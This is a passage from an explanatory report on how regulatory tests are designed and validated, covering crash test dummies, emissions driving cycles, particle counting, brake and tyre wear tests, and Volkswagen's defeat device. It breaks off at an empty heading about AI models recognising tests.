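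The judges struck out only the paragraph that named the J963 dummy. They told NHTSA to write dummy specifications that would give comparable results in different laboratories, and to delay the passive restraint requirement until a reasonable time afterwards. They also sent the rule back for NHTSA to reconsider its effect on soft-top convertibles, which could hardly pass a rollover test.

The manufacturers had also argued that the dummy poorly predicted what happens to a human being. The court said it did not need to decide this, so its ruling covered reproducibility but not validity. A dummy that gave the same wrong results in every laboratory would have met the judges' definition of objective.

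### How much of the delay came from the dummy

Without a lawful dummy, the government could not enforce the injury limits either, as the Sixth Circuit explained in *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973). The earlier ruling had indefinitely postponed every option open to manufacturers after August 1973 except seat belts with an ignition interlock, which prevents the engine from starting until the people in front have buckled up. NHTSA could not hold even those belts to the injury limits. They had to meet Standard 209 instead, an older rule that regulated the belt rather than the passenger's injuries, and covered its width, its breaking strength and whether its colour would run.

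That spring, Transportation Secretary Claude Brinegar wrote to Senator Warren Magnuson that the dummy had become NHTSA's principal focus. He said the agency was proposing a new specification and had to consider the comments on the dummy before deciding when to require passive restraints. In the meantime, the agency proposed letting manufacturers use the new dummy for optional systems. General Motors was planning to build up to 100,000 cars with airbags in the 1974 model year.

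NHTSA adopted the new specification in August 1973. It was based on General Motors' Hybrid II dummy and set out the design in drawings, along with tests that each dummy had to pass. In 1971 the agency had already pointed out that the law allowed it to fix a dummy's design with blueprints, because a dummy is a measuring instrument and the rule against dictating designs applies only to the products being regulated.

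The repair took about eight months, but more than a decade passed before the government made passive restraints compulsory. The D.C. Circuit's *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979) explains much of the delay. Motorists hated the interlock, and in late 1974 Congress banned it and gave itself the power to veto future passive-restraint rules. In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman concluded that passive restraints were feasible and would save lives, but he expected the public to resist them, so he proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, reopened the question four months later and issued a rule requiring passive restraints in the largest cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984.

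The D.C. Circuit upheld Adams's rule. The petitioners had attacked the evidence for airbags, but by then the government had run more than 2,000 airbag crash tests, including 274 with dummies and 188 with human volunteers. The court warned that because the standard rested on experiments, the department had to monitor what happened on the road and make changes where needed. But the Reagan administration rescinded the rule in 1981. The Supreme Court overturned the rescission in 1983, and a new rule in 1984 phased in passive protection starting with the 1987 models.

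Most of this delay was political, and the dummy's direct share looks small. The new specification arrived two years before the original deadline of August 1975, so NHTSA could plausibly have required passive restraints within a year or so of that date. The dummy's indirect effect may have been larger, because the ruling left the interlock as the only compulsory system for 1974 models, and anger at the interlock led to the congressional veto and to Coleman's caution. But Ford and other manufacturers had asked for the interlock option before the court ruled, and most would probably have chosen it over airbags anyway.

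### A small woman scaled down from a man

General Motors followed the Hybrid II with the Hybrid III, which NHTSA still uses in frontal crash tests. The main version represents a man of average size. Another represents a 5th-percentile woman, who is smaller than about 95% of adult women. According to NHTSA's *THOR 5TH Overview*, engineers developed this dummy more than 35 years ago, mostly by scaling down data from men. NHTSA intended the average man and the small woman to serve as "bookends", according to its *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; THOR 50th Percentile Adult Male Test Dummy* (2023).

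The two dummies did not always undergo the same test. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2003), NHTSA was still proposing to raise the maximum speed of the small female dummy's belted crash test to match the male dummy's. The New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which crashes new cars and gives them star ratings for buyers, also uses both dummies. Its frontal test puts the male dummy in the driver's seat and the female dummy in the front passenger seat. The ratings set no legal minimum, but a manufacturer that wants to advertise five stars has to design for those dummies in those seats.

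Writing a dummy's specifications into regulation also makes them slow to correct. In 2014 the car makers' trade association petitioned NHTSA to revise the chest jacket and spine box of the small female Hybrid III. NHTSA (2025) published the final rule in January 2025, but postponed its effective date to March under the new administration's regulatory freeze.

### Building the THOR-05F

A new small female dummy, the THOR-05F (Test Device for Human Occupant Restraint), has gone through the kind of development that the J963 dummy lacked. Between 2015 and 2018, NHTSA and the manufacturer Humanetics built three prototypes. NHTSA then checked that they responded like human bodies, survived repeated crashes and gave consistent results. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes this work.

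To see whether a dummy responds like a person, researchers put it and donated human bodies through the same tests and compare the forces and movements. NHTSA turns the difference into a score, where lower is closer to human and the target is below 2. The new dummy averages 1.21, while the older small female Hybrid III averages 2.66. The Hybrid III meets the target only for the head and scores worst for the chest, at 4.25.

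The prototypes did well in the front seat but broke in the back seat. The researchers ran a rear seat on a sled through a 35-mile-an-hour crash that peaked at 40 g. They left out the devices that tighten a modern belt and then let it give a little, so the belt loaded the chest hard. The dummy's ribs bent permanently, its instruments broke and the researchers lost data. It is hard to make a chest that is soft enough to behave like a small woman's and strong enough to use again. In a redesign that began in 2023, NHTSA changed the materials, the geometry and the position of the sensors, and the new version came through the same test without significant damage. Its chest was almost as realistic as that of the 2018 design, scoring 1.5 against 1.4 on a scale where lower is better.

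The agency then tested whether the dummy gave consistent results. It ran 19 component tests, such as swinging a 14-kilogram weight into the chest at 4.3 metres a second, five times each in six series, for a total of 570 tests. Three series used three different dummies in NHTSA's own laboratory, and the other three used the same dummy at three outside laboratories. Hutter and colleagues say the purpose was to ensure "objectivity", the word from the 1966 act. For each measurement they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, and accepted the dummy if this was no more than 10%. Every measurement passed, with coefficients of 2.2 to 3.3% for the head and 9.5% for the face, which was the least consistent.

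NHTSA used these results to set the range within which any THOR-05F must fall before a laboratory may use it. For the chest, the range is the average plus or minus 10%, which is generous for some measurements and tight for others. Peak force in the upper chest test had a coefficient of variation of 4.5%, so if the results follow a normal distribution, about one test in forty would fall outside the range. For compression of the lower chest, the coefficient was 8.5%, and nearly one test in four would fall outside. Some of those failures would come from dummies that need adjusting, but laboratories should expect to repeat that test fairly often.

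On 20 November 2025, the U.S. Department of Transportation released the dummy's design drawings, its assembly manual, the procedures for checking each dummy, and the reports on durability and consistency. *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Design* (2025) describes a dummy with more than 150 sensors. Any company can now build one to the same plans, which nobody could have done from J963.

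### What the new dummy cannot yet do

Before a regulator can set a limit on a dummy's readings, someone has to work out how those readings relate to injuries, such as how often a crash that compresses the dummy's chest by 40 millimetres would break a woman's ribs. Researchers find out by running the same crash on donated bodies and on the dummy. They record which bones broke and what the dummy measured, then fit a curve that gives the chance of injury at each reading. The regulator picks a point on the curve as the limit.

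These curves were unfinished for the THOR-05F in early 2026. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), a report to Congress, lists work under way on the neck, chest, abdomen, pelvis, hip, shin and ankle. The procedures for seating the dummy were unfinished too. Before settling the limits, NHTSA planned to crash production cars with the redesigned dummy and compare the results with those from the old dummy in the same models.

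The rulemaking for the female dummy has been delayed repeatedly. According to Humanetics, the dummy's manufacturer, the spring 2023 federal agenda scheduled NHTSA's proposal for that December. By the spring 2024 agenda, the date had moved from September 2024 to May 2025. No proposal appears to have followed. The Transportation Department says it will consider the dummy for ratings and compliance tests once it has published a final rule, and NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reported that this was not expected until 2027 or 2028. In June 2026, Humanetics (2026) still described regulators in the United States, the European Union and China as moving towards adoption. Adoption of the male THOR has also been slow. NHTSA proposed it in 2023 and was still considering the comments in 2026.

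In a law review essay, Vogel (2026) argues that NHTSA should require the dummy in crash ratings, where it would not have to set a legal minimum. That might be quicker, but NHTSA would still need injury curves to turn the dummy's readings into stars.

### What the old dummy left unmeasured

A recent NHTSA study of real crashes estimated that women's risk of at least a moderate injury in frontal crashes was 46% higher than men's, and 128% higher for the foot and ankle. The analysis allowed for factors such as seating position and belt use. Differences in serious injuries to the head, neck, chest and abdomen in frontal crashes were not statistically significant.

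In similar crashes, women were about 18% more likely to die than men in cars from model years 1960 to 2009, but 6.3% more likely in cars from 2010 to 2020, and 2.9% in the newest of those. The gap narrowed while the Hybrid III was the only female frontal dummy in the rules, so the old dummy did not stop manufacturers from making cars safer for women. NHTSA links the improvement to better airbags and to belts that limit the load on the chest.

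The remaining gap is largest in the legs and feet, where the Hybrid III is a poor match for a small woman's body. It scores 2.35 there, against 1.22 for the THOR-05F (lower is better). The same crash study found that height was not significantly associated with risk for 86% of the injuries it examined. If size explains little of the difference between women and men, scaling down a man's data would probably miss much of it. This evidence is suggestive, but nobody has yet shown that cars designed around the new dummy would injure fewer women.

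The THOR-05F will also leave a gap, because it represents a very small woman and no US rule or rating uses a dummy of an average-sized one. *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests* (Svensson, 2026) compared average-sized male and female dummies in seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4. Crash records had shown that the two seats protected women's and men's necks differently. In rear impacts at 16 kilometres an hour, the two dummies moved noticeably differently, and Svensson concludes that testing one sex cannot show how a seat will perform for the other. NHTSA is collecting data on whether it needs an average female dummy for frontal crashes.

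## How were the tests behind car emissions limits built?

Exhaust is harder to test than a frontal crash because emissions depend on how the car is driven. A car pulling away from a traffic light burns extra fuel. A car that has stood overnight starts with a cold engine and, if it has one, a cold catalytic converter, which does very little until it warms up. An idling car pollutes without covering any distance, so its emissions per mile are infinite. A limit in grams per mile therefore makes sense only with a fixed way of driving. Engineers call this a driving cycle, a table of the speed the car must be doing at each second of the test.

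### A drive around Los Angeles

California limited exhaust pollution starting with 1966 models, and the federal government followed with 1968 models. Both tested cars on a short cycle of seven driving modes, such as idling and steady cruising, repeated several times. The first limits applied to the concentration of pollutants in the exhaust, which an instrument can read directly. But a big engine produces more exhaust than a small one, so two cars with the same reading could emit very different amounts of pollution.

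Engineers in California had also been looking for a real route that represented typical driving. They settled on LA4, a 12-mile figure-eight loop near downtown Los Angeles, according to Wikiwand, a site that republishes Wikipedia. Federal engineers then drove the loop repeatedly, recorded the car's speed throughout and chose the most representative run. Because 12 miles was longer than an average urban trip, they cut the recording to 7.5 miles. *Development of the Federal Urban Driving Schedule* (1973) explains how they did this while preserving features such as average speed, idling time and number of stops. The paper also compares emissions over the short schedule and the full LA4 schedule.

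The finished schedule lasts just under 23 minutes, with an average speed of 19.6 miles an hour and a maximum of 56.7, according to DieselNet's *FTP-72 (UDDS)*. After consulting the manufacturers, the engineers also capped acceleration and braking at 3.3 miles an hour per second. At that rate a car takes about 18 seconds to reach 60 miles an hour, and many drivers accelerated faster than that.

The government adopted the schedule for 1972 models. The limits depended on the original test for more than twenty years before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added a supplementary test in 1996 to cover kinds of driving that the original represented badly. EPA's *Final Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* lists these as hard acceleration, high speed, rapid changes of speed, driving just after start-up and the use of air conditioning.

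### From a speed trace to grams per mile

In the laboratory, the car stands on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that turn under the driven wheels and resist them roughly as a road would. A driver works the pedals to match the speed trace on a screen. A pump draws all the exhaust into a tunnel, along with enough clean air to keep the total flow constant. Because the flow is constant, a small, steady sample drawn from the tunnel into a bag captures the same fraction of the car's emissions every second. Afterward, a technician measures the concentration of each pollutant in the bag and multiplies it by the total volume that passed through the tunnel to get the grams emitted.

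In the 1972 version of the test, the car drove the schedule once, from a cold start. Before those cars went on sale, Congress passed the Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970, which required 1975 models to meet carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon limits 90% lower than those for 1970 models. Congress left the test to the EPA. The 1970 limits were based on the old seven-mode cycle, so the agency had to convert them to the new test before cutting them by 90%. The old carbon monoxide limit converted to 34 grams a mile, so the new limit became 3.4.

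For 1975 models the EPA also added a hot start. As DieselNet's *FTP-75* sets out, the driver completes the schedule from cold, switches off the engine for ten minutes and then repeats the first 505 seconds. There is no need to repeat the rest, because the engine has warmed up by then however it started. The laboratory calculates the result like this:

grams per mile = 0.43 × (C + S) / 7.5 + 0.57 × (H + S) / 7.5

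C is the grams emitted in the first 505 seconds after the cold start, S the grams in the remaining 867 seconds, and H the grams in the repeated 505 seconds after the hot start. Each bracket covers a full 7.5-mile trip. The weights represent how often drivers start with a cold engine versus a warm one.

Suppose a car emits 33 grams of carbon monoxide in the first phase, 6 in the second and 9 in the repeat. Its cold trip comes to 39 / 7.5 = 5.2 grams a mile and its hot trip to 15 / 7.5 = 2.0. The weighted result is 2.24 + 1.14 = 3.38, so the car just meets the limit of 3.4. Equal weights would have given 3.6, and the car would have failed. The cold trip alone would have exceeded the limit by more than half. The choice of weights, which looked like a technical detail, therefore helped determine how strict the limit was.

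When Congress wrote the 1970 limits, it could rely on a working dynamometer test, several years of experience with legal limits and a recorded route through Los Angeles. The EPA worked out the hot start and its weights under the pressure of the new law. The deadline still slipped, mainly over whether engines could meet the 3.4-gram limit, which did not apply until the 1981 models. Whether strict limits are a good way to encourage better engines is a separate question.

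### When soot became too light to weigh

Europe later faced the opposite problem. It already had a limit, but its test was becoming too insensitive for newer cars. Since 1992 it had limited the soot from diesel cars by weight. The laboratory draws some of the diluted exhaust through a paper-like filter and weighs the filter before and after. In the early 2000s, manufacturers began fitting diesel particulate filters, which force the exhaust through porous ceramic walls that trap the soot. According to the review *Solid Particle Number (SPN) Portable Emissions Measurement Systems (PEMS)*, the cars then emitted so little soot that its weight was close to the smallest amount the method could detect.

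Weight was also a doubtful measure of harm. Many health experts had come to suspect that the smallest particles, less than 100 nanometres across, did the most damage, but these add very little to the total weight. A particle 1,000 nanometres across weighs as much as a thousand particles 100 nanometres across.

In 2001 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom set up the Particle Measurement Programme under the United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules. Switzerland joined, and Japan and South Korea helped with the later testing. The British transport department chaired the group. It had to find a way to measure very low emissions that was good enough for type approval, the official testing a new model must pass before it goes on sale. The group had no medical expertise and did not try to settle which particles do the most harm. It proceeded on the precautionary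 principle.

The programme first tried a wide range of instruments, which measured the particles' mass, number, surface area or chemistry. It then put the best of them through harder tests in a single laboratory. Two methods passed, an improved way of weighing the particles and a new way of counting them.

### Deciding what counts as a particle

Exhaust particles are hard to count because hot exhaust contains vapours that condense into droplets as it cools. The number of droplets depends on how quickly the exhaust cools and how much air it mixes with, so two laboratories with slightly different equipment could get very different counts from the same car.

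The programme dealt with this by defining a "solid particle", for the law's purposes, as whatever remains after a set procedure. The apparatus dilutes the sample at 150 degrees Celsius and then holds it at 300 degrees for about a fifth of a second, which evaporates the droplets. More clean air cools the sample and stops the vapour condensing again. A counter then grows each remaining particle in alcohol vapour until it is big enough to detect. The designers chose a counter that misses most particles below about 23 nanometres, to avoid counting any stray droplets.

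The definition is somewhat arbitrary, since a different temperature or cut-off would give a different count. But any laboratory can follow it.

### One Peugeot, nine laboratories

The programme then ran an interlaboratory study, described in *Particle Measurement Programme (PMP) Light-duty Inter-laboratory Correlation Exercise (ILCE_LD) Final Report* (Andersson, Giechaskiel and colleagues, 2007). Between November 2004 and the summer of 2006, a Peugeot 407 diesel with a particulate filter travelled to nine laboratories in Europe, Japan and South Korea. The organisers called it the Golden Vehicle because it was the common reference. A particle counting system travelled with it, as did an engineer to see that everyone followed the protocol. All the laboratories used fuel and oil from the same batches. The European Commission's laboratory at Ispra in Italy tested the car at the beginning, middle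 and end of the study to check that the car itself was not changing.

The laboratories also tested 15 other vehicles: five diesels with particulate filters, six diesels without them, three petrol cars that injected fuel directly into the cylinders, and one conventional petrol car.

Weighing particles worked poorly for clean cars. The Golden Vehicle averaged 0.34 milligrams per kilometre, against a limit at the time of 25. One laboratory measured the background in its own equipment and got the equivalent of 0.44, more than the car's average. A laboratory in Japan recorded minus 0.27 on one test. Andersson and colleagues concluded that at least 95% of what the laboratories weighed was vapour that had stuck to the filter. Counting particles separated the car from the background much more clearly, because the car averaged about 80 billion particles per kilometre and the background was about 200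 million.

Results varied only slightly less between laboratories for counting particles than for weighing them, with coefficients of variation of 31% and 35%. Within a single laboratory, weighing looked better, with a scatter of 26% or less for most of the filter-equipped cars. The counts typically scattered by about 30%, and by 78% for one van.

Andersson and colleagues rightly argue that this comparison is misleading, because an instrument can give repeatable readings by missing real changes, as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees does. A particulate filter burns off its soot every thousand kilometres or so. The trapped soot helps to catch particles, so emissions rise about fourfold after the burn-off and then fall as the filter fills up again. The counters detected this change but the scales did not, so some of the scatter in the counts was real variation in the cars' emissions. On diesels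 without filters, which emit steadily, the counts scattered by 2 to 7% and the weights by 2 to 11%.

The organisers had also favoured weighing in the comparison by treating it as the reference method and excluding tests in which the weight looked odd, even if the count looked normal. With those tests included, the scatter between laboratories was about 29% for counting and 41% for weighing.

The carmakers' international association, OICA, had reviewed the available techniques for the programme and concluded that only weighing met the requirements for type approval. The industry sat on the working group but did not support the principles of the interlaboratory study. It had a reasonable point that weighing was a settled method and counters were new to most laboratories. But weighing was of little use for very clean cars because it could not distinguish their emissions from the background in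 an empty tunnel.

A better objection is that the 31% spread makes the counting method look more consistent than it would be in practice, because every laboratory used the same travelling instrument. When laboratories ran other instruments beside it, copies of the same design read about 15% lower, as did a commercial system built to the new specification. Systems that manufacturers had adapted from other uses read about 40% lower. Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that the spread would grow once each laboratory bought its own equipment.

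### How 600 billion became the limit

European legislators acted without waiting for the final report. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 715/2007* (2007), dated the same month as the report, required the Commission to set a limit on particle numbers once the programme was complete, and no later than the start of the Euro 6 emissions standard. The new limit was to "correlate broadly" with the existing limits on weight. In May 2007, UNECE's *Proposal for draft Supplement 7 to the 05 series of amendments* (2007) had already presented the British text of both measurement methods to the UN working party.

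In July 2008 the Commission added a limit for diesel cars of 6×10¹¹ (600 billion) particles per kilometre. It applied to new models from September 2011 and to all new cars from January 2013, a decade after the programme began. *Future European Emission Standards for Vehicles* (2009), from the Commission's research centre, credits the interlaboratory study with providing the scientific basis for the limit.

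Andersson and colleagues had suggested choosing a number by taking the average of the cars with efficient filters, which they put at about 60 billion, and adding several standard deviations. For the standard deviation, they used the worst scatter in the data, which was about 90% of the average, or 54 billion. They did not say how many standard deviations to add. Ten gives exactly 600 billion, though this may be a coincidence.

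Given this result, a scatter of 31% does little harm for most cars. The Golden Vehicle's average was about 21 standard deviations below the limit, so a lawful car of that kind would almost never fail by chance. Even the cleanest diesel without a filter emitted more than 20 trillion particles per kilometre, over thirty times the limit, so it would almost never pass. A rough measurement can support a limit if hardly any products fall near it. In the earlier example, where a product had a true value of 95 and the limit was 100, the same scatter would often have made a lawful product fail.

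One car in the study, a Toyota Avensis with a more porous filter than the others, had five particle counts ranging from 410 to 849 billion. Three of them would have met the limit and two would not. Weighing the particles could not distinguish this car from those with better filters.

The limit made particulate filters practically necessary on diesels, according to *Calibrations, Validations, and Checks of a Dual 23 nm and 10 nm*, a 2024 paper on portable counters. The choice of driving cycle seems to have mattered less here than it had in Los Angeles. When one laboratory drove the Golden Vehicle on several cycles, every cold start gave roughly 100 billion particles per kilometre. The gap between laboratory and road was far larger for diesels' nitrogen oxides, as the Volkswagen case showed.

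The new method also dropped a backup filter and used one filter for the whole test instead of two, which cut the measured weight for the cleanest cars by 30 to 50%. Andersson and colleagues advised allowing for this in any new limit. The Commission lowered the weight limit from 5.0 to 4.5 milligrams so that the new procedure would not loosen the rule.

Petrol cars were harder to bring under the limit. The direct-injection models in the study had emitted 3 to 10 trillion particles per kilometre, far above the diesel limit. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 459/2012* (2012) allowed new models of this kind 6 trillion from September 2014 and lowered this to 600 billion only from September 2017. The Commission admitted that petrol particles might differ in size and chemistry from the diesel particles for which the programme had developed its method, and promised to keep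 the method under review. Some measurement questions remained open after the limit took effect. The law did not specify which test particles laboratories should use to calibrate their counters, a choice that affects the reading. A later study, *Particle Measurement Programme (PMP)*, compared several laboratories' counters to help settle this. In *Solid sub-23nm particle number emission measurement inter-laboratory comparison exercise*, ten laboratories tried out counters that detect particles down to 10 nanometres, the threshold used in the latest European standard, Euro 7.

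### Brake dust

Euro 7 has applied to new models of cars and vans since 29 November 2026 and will cover every new car and van from 29 November 2027, according to Tyre Trade's *Understanding Euro 7 and implications for tyres*. Unlike earlier standards, it also covers particles from brakes and tyres, which electric cars produce too.

Regulators had a test for brake dust before they set a limit on it. The UN programme that had worked on counting soot moved on to brake dust, and its test became UN Global Technical Regulation No. 24 in 2023, a year before the EU adopted Euro 7. The laboratory mounts a brake in an enclosed chamber and runs it through a fixed schedule of 303 stops over 192 simulated kilometres. Clean air carries the airborne dust onto filters, which the laboratory weighs. Euro 7 limits most cars to 7 milligrams per kilometre and fully electric cars, which do much of their slowing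 with the motor, to 3.

The legal paperwork took longer than the science. A global technical regulation describes a test but doesn't provide for approving vehicles, so in March 2026 the UN forum turned the method into a full regulation, No. 179, and added limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *Brake particle measurement* (2026) records 34 votes in favour and none against, with Japan abstaining. In June the Commission amended Euro 7 to refer to the new regulation, which the UK government (2026) describes as keeping the EU in line with international rules. The amendment appeared in the EU's official journal on 3 September, according to Europalov's *Delegert kommisjonsforordning (EU) 2026/1214* (2026). Manufacturers had known the test for three years, but the final legal text came less than three months before the first deadline.

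### Tyre wear

When the EU adopted Euro 7 in 2024, it could not yet include a limit for tyre wear. It set dates for limits to take effect and relied on the UN to produce them in time.

In February 2024 a UN working party adopted a test for car tyres. It planned to use the test on tyres already on the market and to set limits by September 2025, according to Tyrepress' *UNECE adopts tyre abrasion measuring methodology* (2024). In one version of the test, cars drive about 8,000 kilometres on public roads, and testers weigh the tyres before and after, much as the treadwear convoys in Texas measured tread. In the other, the tyre runs for 5,044 kilometres indoors against a drum covered in sandpaper. Both versions compare the tyre with a reference tyre, so a score of 1.10 means that the tyre loses 10% more material than the reference tyre.

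No limit had been set by the September 2025 target. GlobalAutoRegs reports that delegates at that month's meeting noted that the road and drum versions agreed poorly in the market data, but much better in a separate campaign designed to compare them. The draft rule nevertheless gave both versions equal standing, so a manufacturer whose tyre fails on the road might pass it on the drum. The separate campaign suggests that careful laboratories can get the two versions to agree, but routine testing may produce results more like the market data.

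The UN forum adopted the regulation for car tyres, No. 186, in June 2026, about nine months later than planned. The limit is 1.00 for normal and snow tyres, with adjustments for some groups, and applies in two stages from mid-2028. The regulation was still adopted two years before the limit takes effect, so the EU's gamble has so far worked for cars.

The tests for van and lorry tyres are less certain. Early tests suggest that van tyres respond to temperature differently from car tyres, according to European Rubber Journal's *UNECE completes work on new car tire abrasion regulation*. The group working on van tyres has postponed its proposed method from September 2026 to February 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Tyre Abrasion task force status report* (2026). Limits for van tyres are expected from 2030 under Euro 7. Limits for lorry and bus tyres are due from 2032, and the group planned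 only a brainstorming session in October 2026 before any testing began.

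## What happens when a product can recognise the test?

The American emissions test follows a published table of the speed a car must be doing at each second. Laboratories need the table to run the same test, and manufacturers need it to know what the law requires. But an engineer can also use it to design a car that is clean at those speeds and dirty at others, or one that detects the test and changes its settings.

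Carmakers had a motive to build diesel cars that could recognise an emissions test. Diesel engines produce a lot of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help to form smog, and removing them adds to the cost of every trip. One device traps the gas and needs regular bursts of extra fuel to clean it out. Another sprays a urea solution into the exhaust from a tank that needs refilling. A car that ran these systems less outside the test would use less fuel and urea.

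### Volkswagen on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to know how diesel cars performed on American roads, because European researchers had found diesels emitting four to seven times the legal limit in real driving. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to find out, with an award of about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

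Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three cars without naming them. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* identifies them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The team put a portable emissions measurement system in each car and drove five routes in California. One was mostly motorway, three ran through Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and one climbed about 1,000 metres towards Mount Baldy. The Los Angeles route was essentially the loop engineers had used to derive the federal test.

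The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit everywhere except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit. On a drive between Los Angeles and Seattle, the Passat averaged six times the limit, though it complied while cruising on flat motorway.

California's official laboratory then ran the two Volkswagens through the standard test. Both passed, with the Jetta emitting 0.022 grams per kilometre and the Passat 0.016, against a limit of about 0.043. On the road, the Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much as it did in the laboratory. The people and instruments on board made it only about 9% heavier than the official test assumed, and the road trips began with a warm engine, which should have lowered its emissions.

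Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars. A second study, by the ICCT (2014), pooled 97 trips by 15 diesels and found strong evidence of a wider problem. But nobody had yet shown that any manufacturer was cheating, and the BMW's mountain result showed that a car that is clean in the laboratory can be dirty on the road for reasons other than cheating.

The EPA and California's regulator pressed Volkswagen for an explanation. In September 2015 the company admitted that its cars had a second engine calibration, intended to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The software detected a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports about 590,000 affected cars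 in the United States, some emitting up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen put the worldwide total at 11 million. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

Regulators had missed this for years because they tested cars in the one place where the software switched the controls fully on. The checks that American rules required on used cars also ran on laboratory rollers, and only heavy trucks had to pass a road test. The Jetta's laboratory results were repeatable, and any other laboratory would probably have reproduced them, but they had almost no validity, so repeating the test would have made regulators more confident in a wrong answer.

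A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add checks for defeat devices, the legal term for equipment that bypasses or disables a required emissions control. According to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015), the agency would no longer rely only on laboratory tests.

### Europe's road test

In January 2011, before the scandal, the European Commission set up a working group to develop a test that better reflected real driving. The group considered generating random driving cycles in the laboratory, but chose to test with portable instruments on public roads.

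A portable system has to do in a car boot what a laboratory does with a tunnel and sample bags. It measures the concentration of NOx in the exhaust and the flow of exhaust, second by second, and uses satellite positioning to work out the distance. The result is:

grams per kilometre = u × sum of (c × q) / d

Here c is the concentration in one second, q is the mass of exhaust that flowed in that second, d is the length of the trip, and u is a constant that converts the units.

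Governments approved the first set of rules in May 2015, four months before Volkswagen's admission, and the European Commission published them as *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016). During this report-only period, manufacturers had to run the road test and report the results to get a new model approved, but the limits were listed as "tbd". The regulation also required manufacturers to enable independent testing of their cars, for instance by supplying adapters for the exhaust pipe.

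A road test needs limits on how the car is driven, because a driver could make almost any car fail by accelerating hard enough, or help it pass by driving very slowly. After each trip, the tester checks the recorded speeds and accelerations and throws out the trip if the driving was abnormal. Manufacturers can still design for these limits, but countless different trips fall within them.

### The conformity factor

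The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, and the first diesels sold under it typically emitted three to seven times that on the road. The second set of rules, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016), set a road limit by multiplying the laboratory limit by a conformity factor. The factor started at 2.1, so from September 2017 a new model could emit 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road. The factor was to fall to 1.5 from 2020, which would lower the road limit to 120 milligrams.

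The two factors had different justifications, and only the 0.5 in the factor of 1.5 was for measurement error. *Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty* (Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues, 2018) explains where the 0.5 came from. A laboratory analyser measures the bags of collected exhaust once, just after calibration, whereas a portable one runs for about two hours, and its zero point can drift. The Commission's scientists first estimated that portable systems added up to 30% to the uncertainty, 20 percentage points of which came from drift. That estimate covered only engines of up to three litres and assumed steady drift, so the final figure of 0.5 was deliberately cautious.

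The rest of the 2.1 gave manufacturers time to adapt. The table splits the allowance using the Commission's own figures for instrument error.

| Stage | Factor | For instrument error (mg/km) | For industry's transition (mg/km) | Road limit (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 2.1 | 40 | 48 | 168 |
| Planned for 2020 | 1.5 | 40 | 0 | 120 |
| Applied from 2020 | 1.43 | 34 | 0 | 114 |
| Euro 6e, adopted in 2022 | 1.10 | 8 | 0 | 88 |

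A car that scored 168 milligrams was almost certainly over the real limit, because even if the instruments had read 50% too high, it would have been emitting 112. When the Commission told the court that the whole allowance was a correction for uncertainty, it obscured a political concession. The concession may have been sensible, since 168 was still far below what most new diesels were emitting. But the campaign group Transport & Environment could fairly complain that governments had pushed through a tolerance of 110% on top of the limit.

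Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which wanted to restrict polluting cars, challenged the factors. In December 2018 the General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled in their favour (*The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities*, 2018). It held that the Commission had no power to change the 80-milligram limit, because the limit was an essential part of a law passed by the EU's legislators. The court added that even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, a gap this large made it impossible to know whether a car met the standard. It kept the factors in force temporarily to avoid a legal vacuum.

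In January 2022 the higher court overturned that ruling without deciding whether the factors were lawful. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022), the rules governed the approval and sale of cars and did not stop cities from restricting where people drove them. The cities were therefore not "directly concerned" and had no right to sue.

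Better instruments did more to settle the dispute than either court. The 2016 regulation required an annual review of the factor. For the first review, Giechaskiel and colleagues estimated the instrument margin at 0.24 to 0.43, using test data from manufacturers and laboratories and 227 usable road tests from the report-only period. DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to the rules, lists later estimates of 0.32 in 2020 and 0.23 in 2021, before Euro 6e cut the margin to 0.10. The European Parliament had wanted to drop the allowance by September 2022, but national governments had refused.

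The road test seems to have worked. DieselNet credits it with forcing manufacturers to fit more robust controls and with greatly increasing compliance under most conditions. Transport & Environment analysed one year of manufacturers' data and found that 87% of cars met the limit without any allowance. Since 2019 the rules have also covered cars already in use, and the Commission and member states must themselves check cars on the market. Manufacturers can no longer know in advance which car, road or day the test will involve.

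### When an AI model recognises a test

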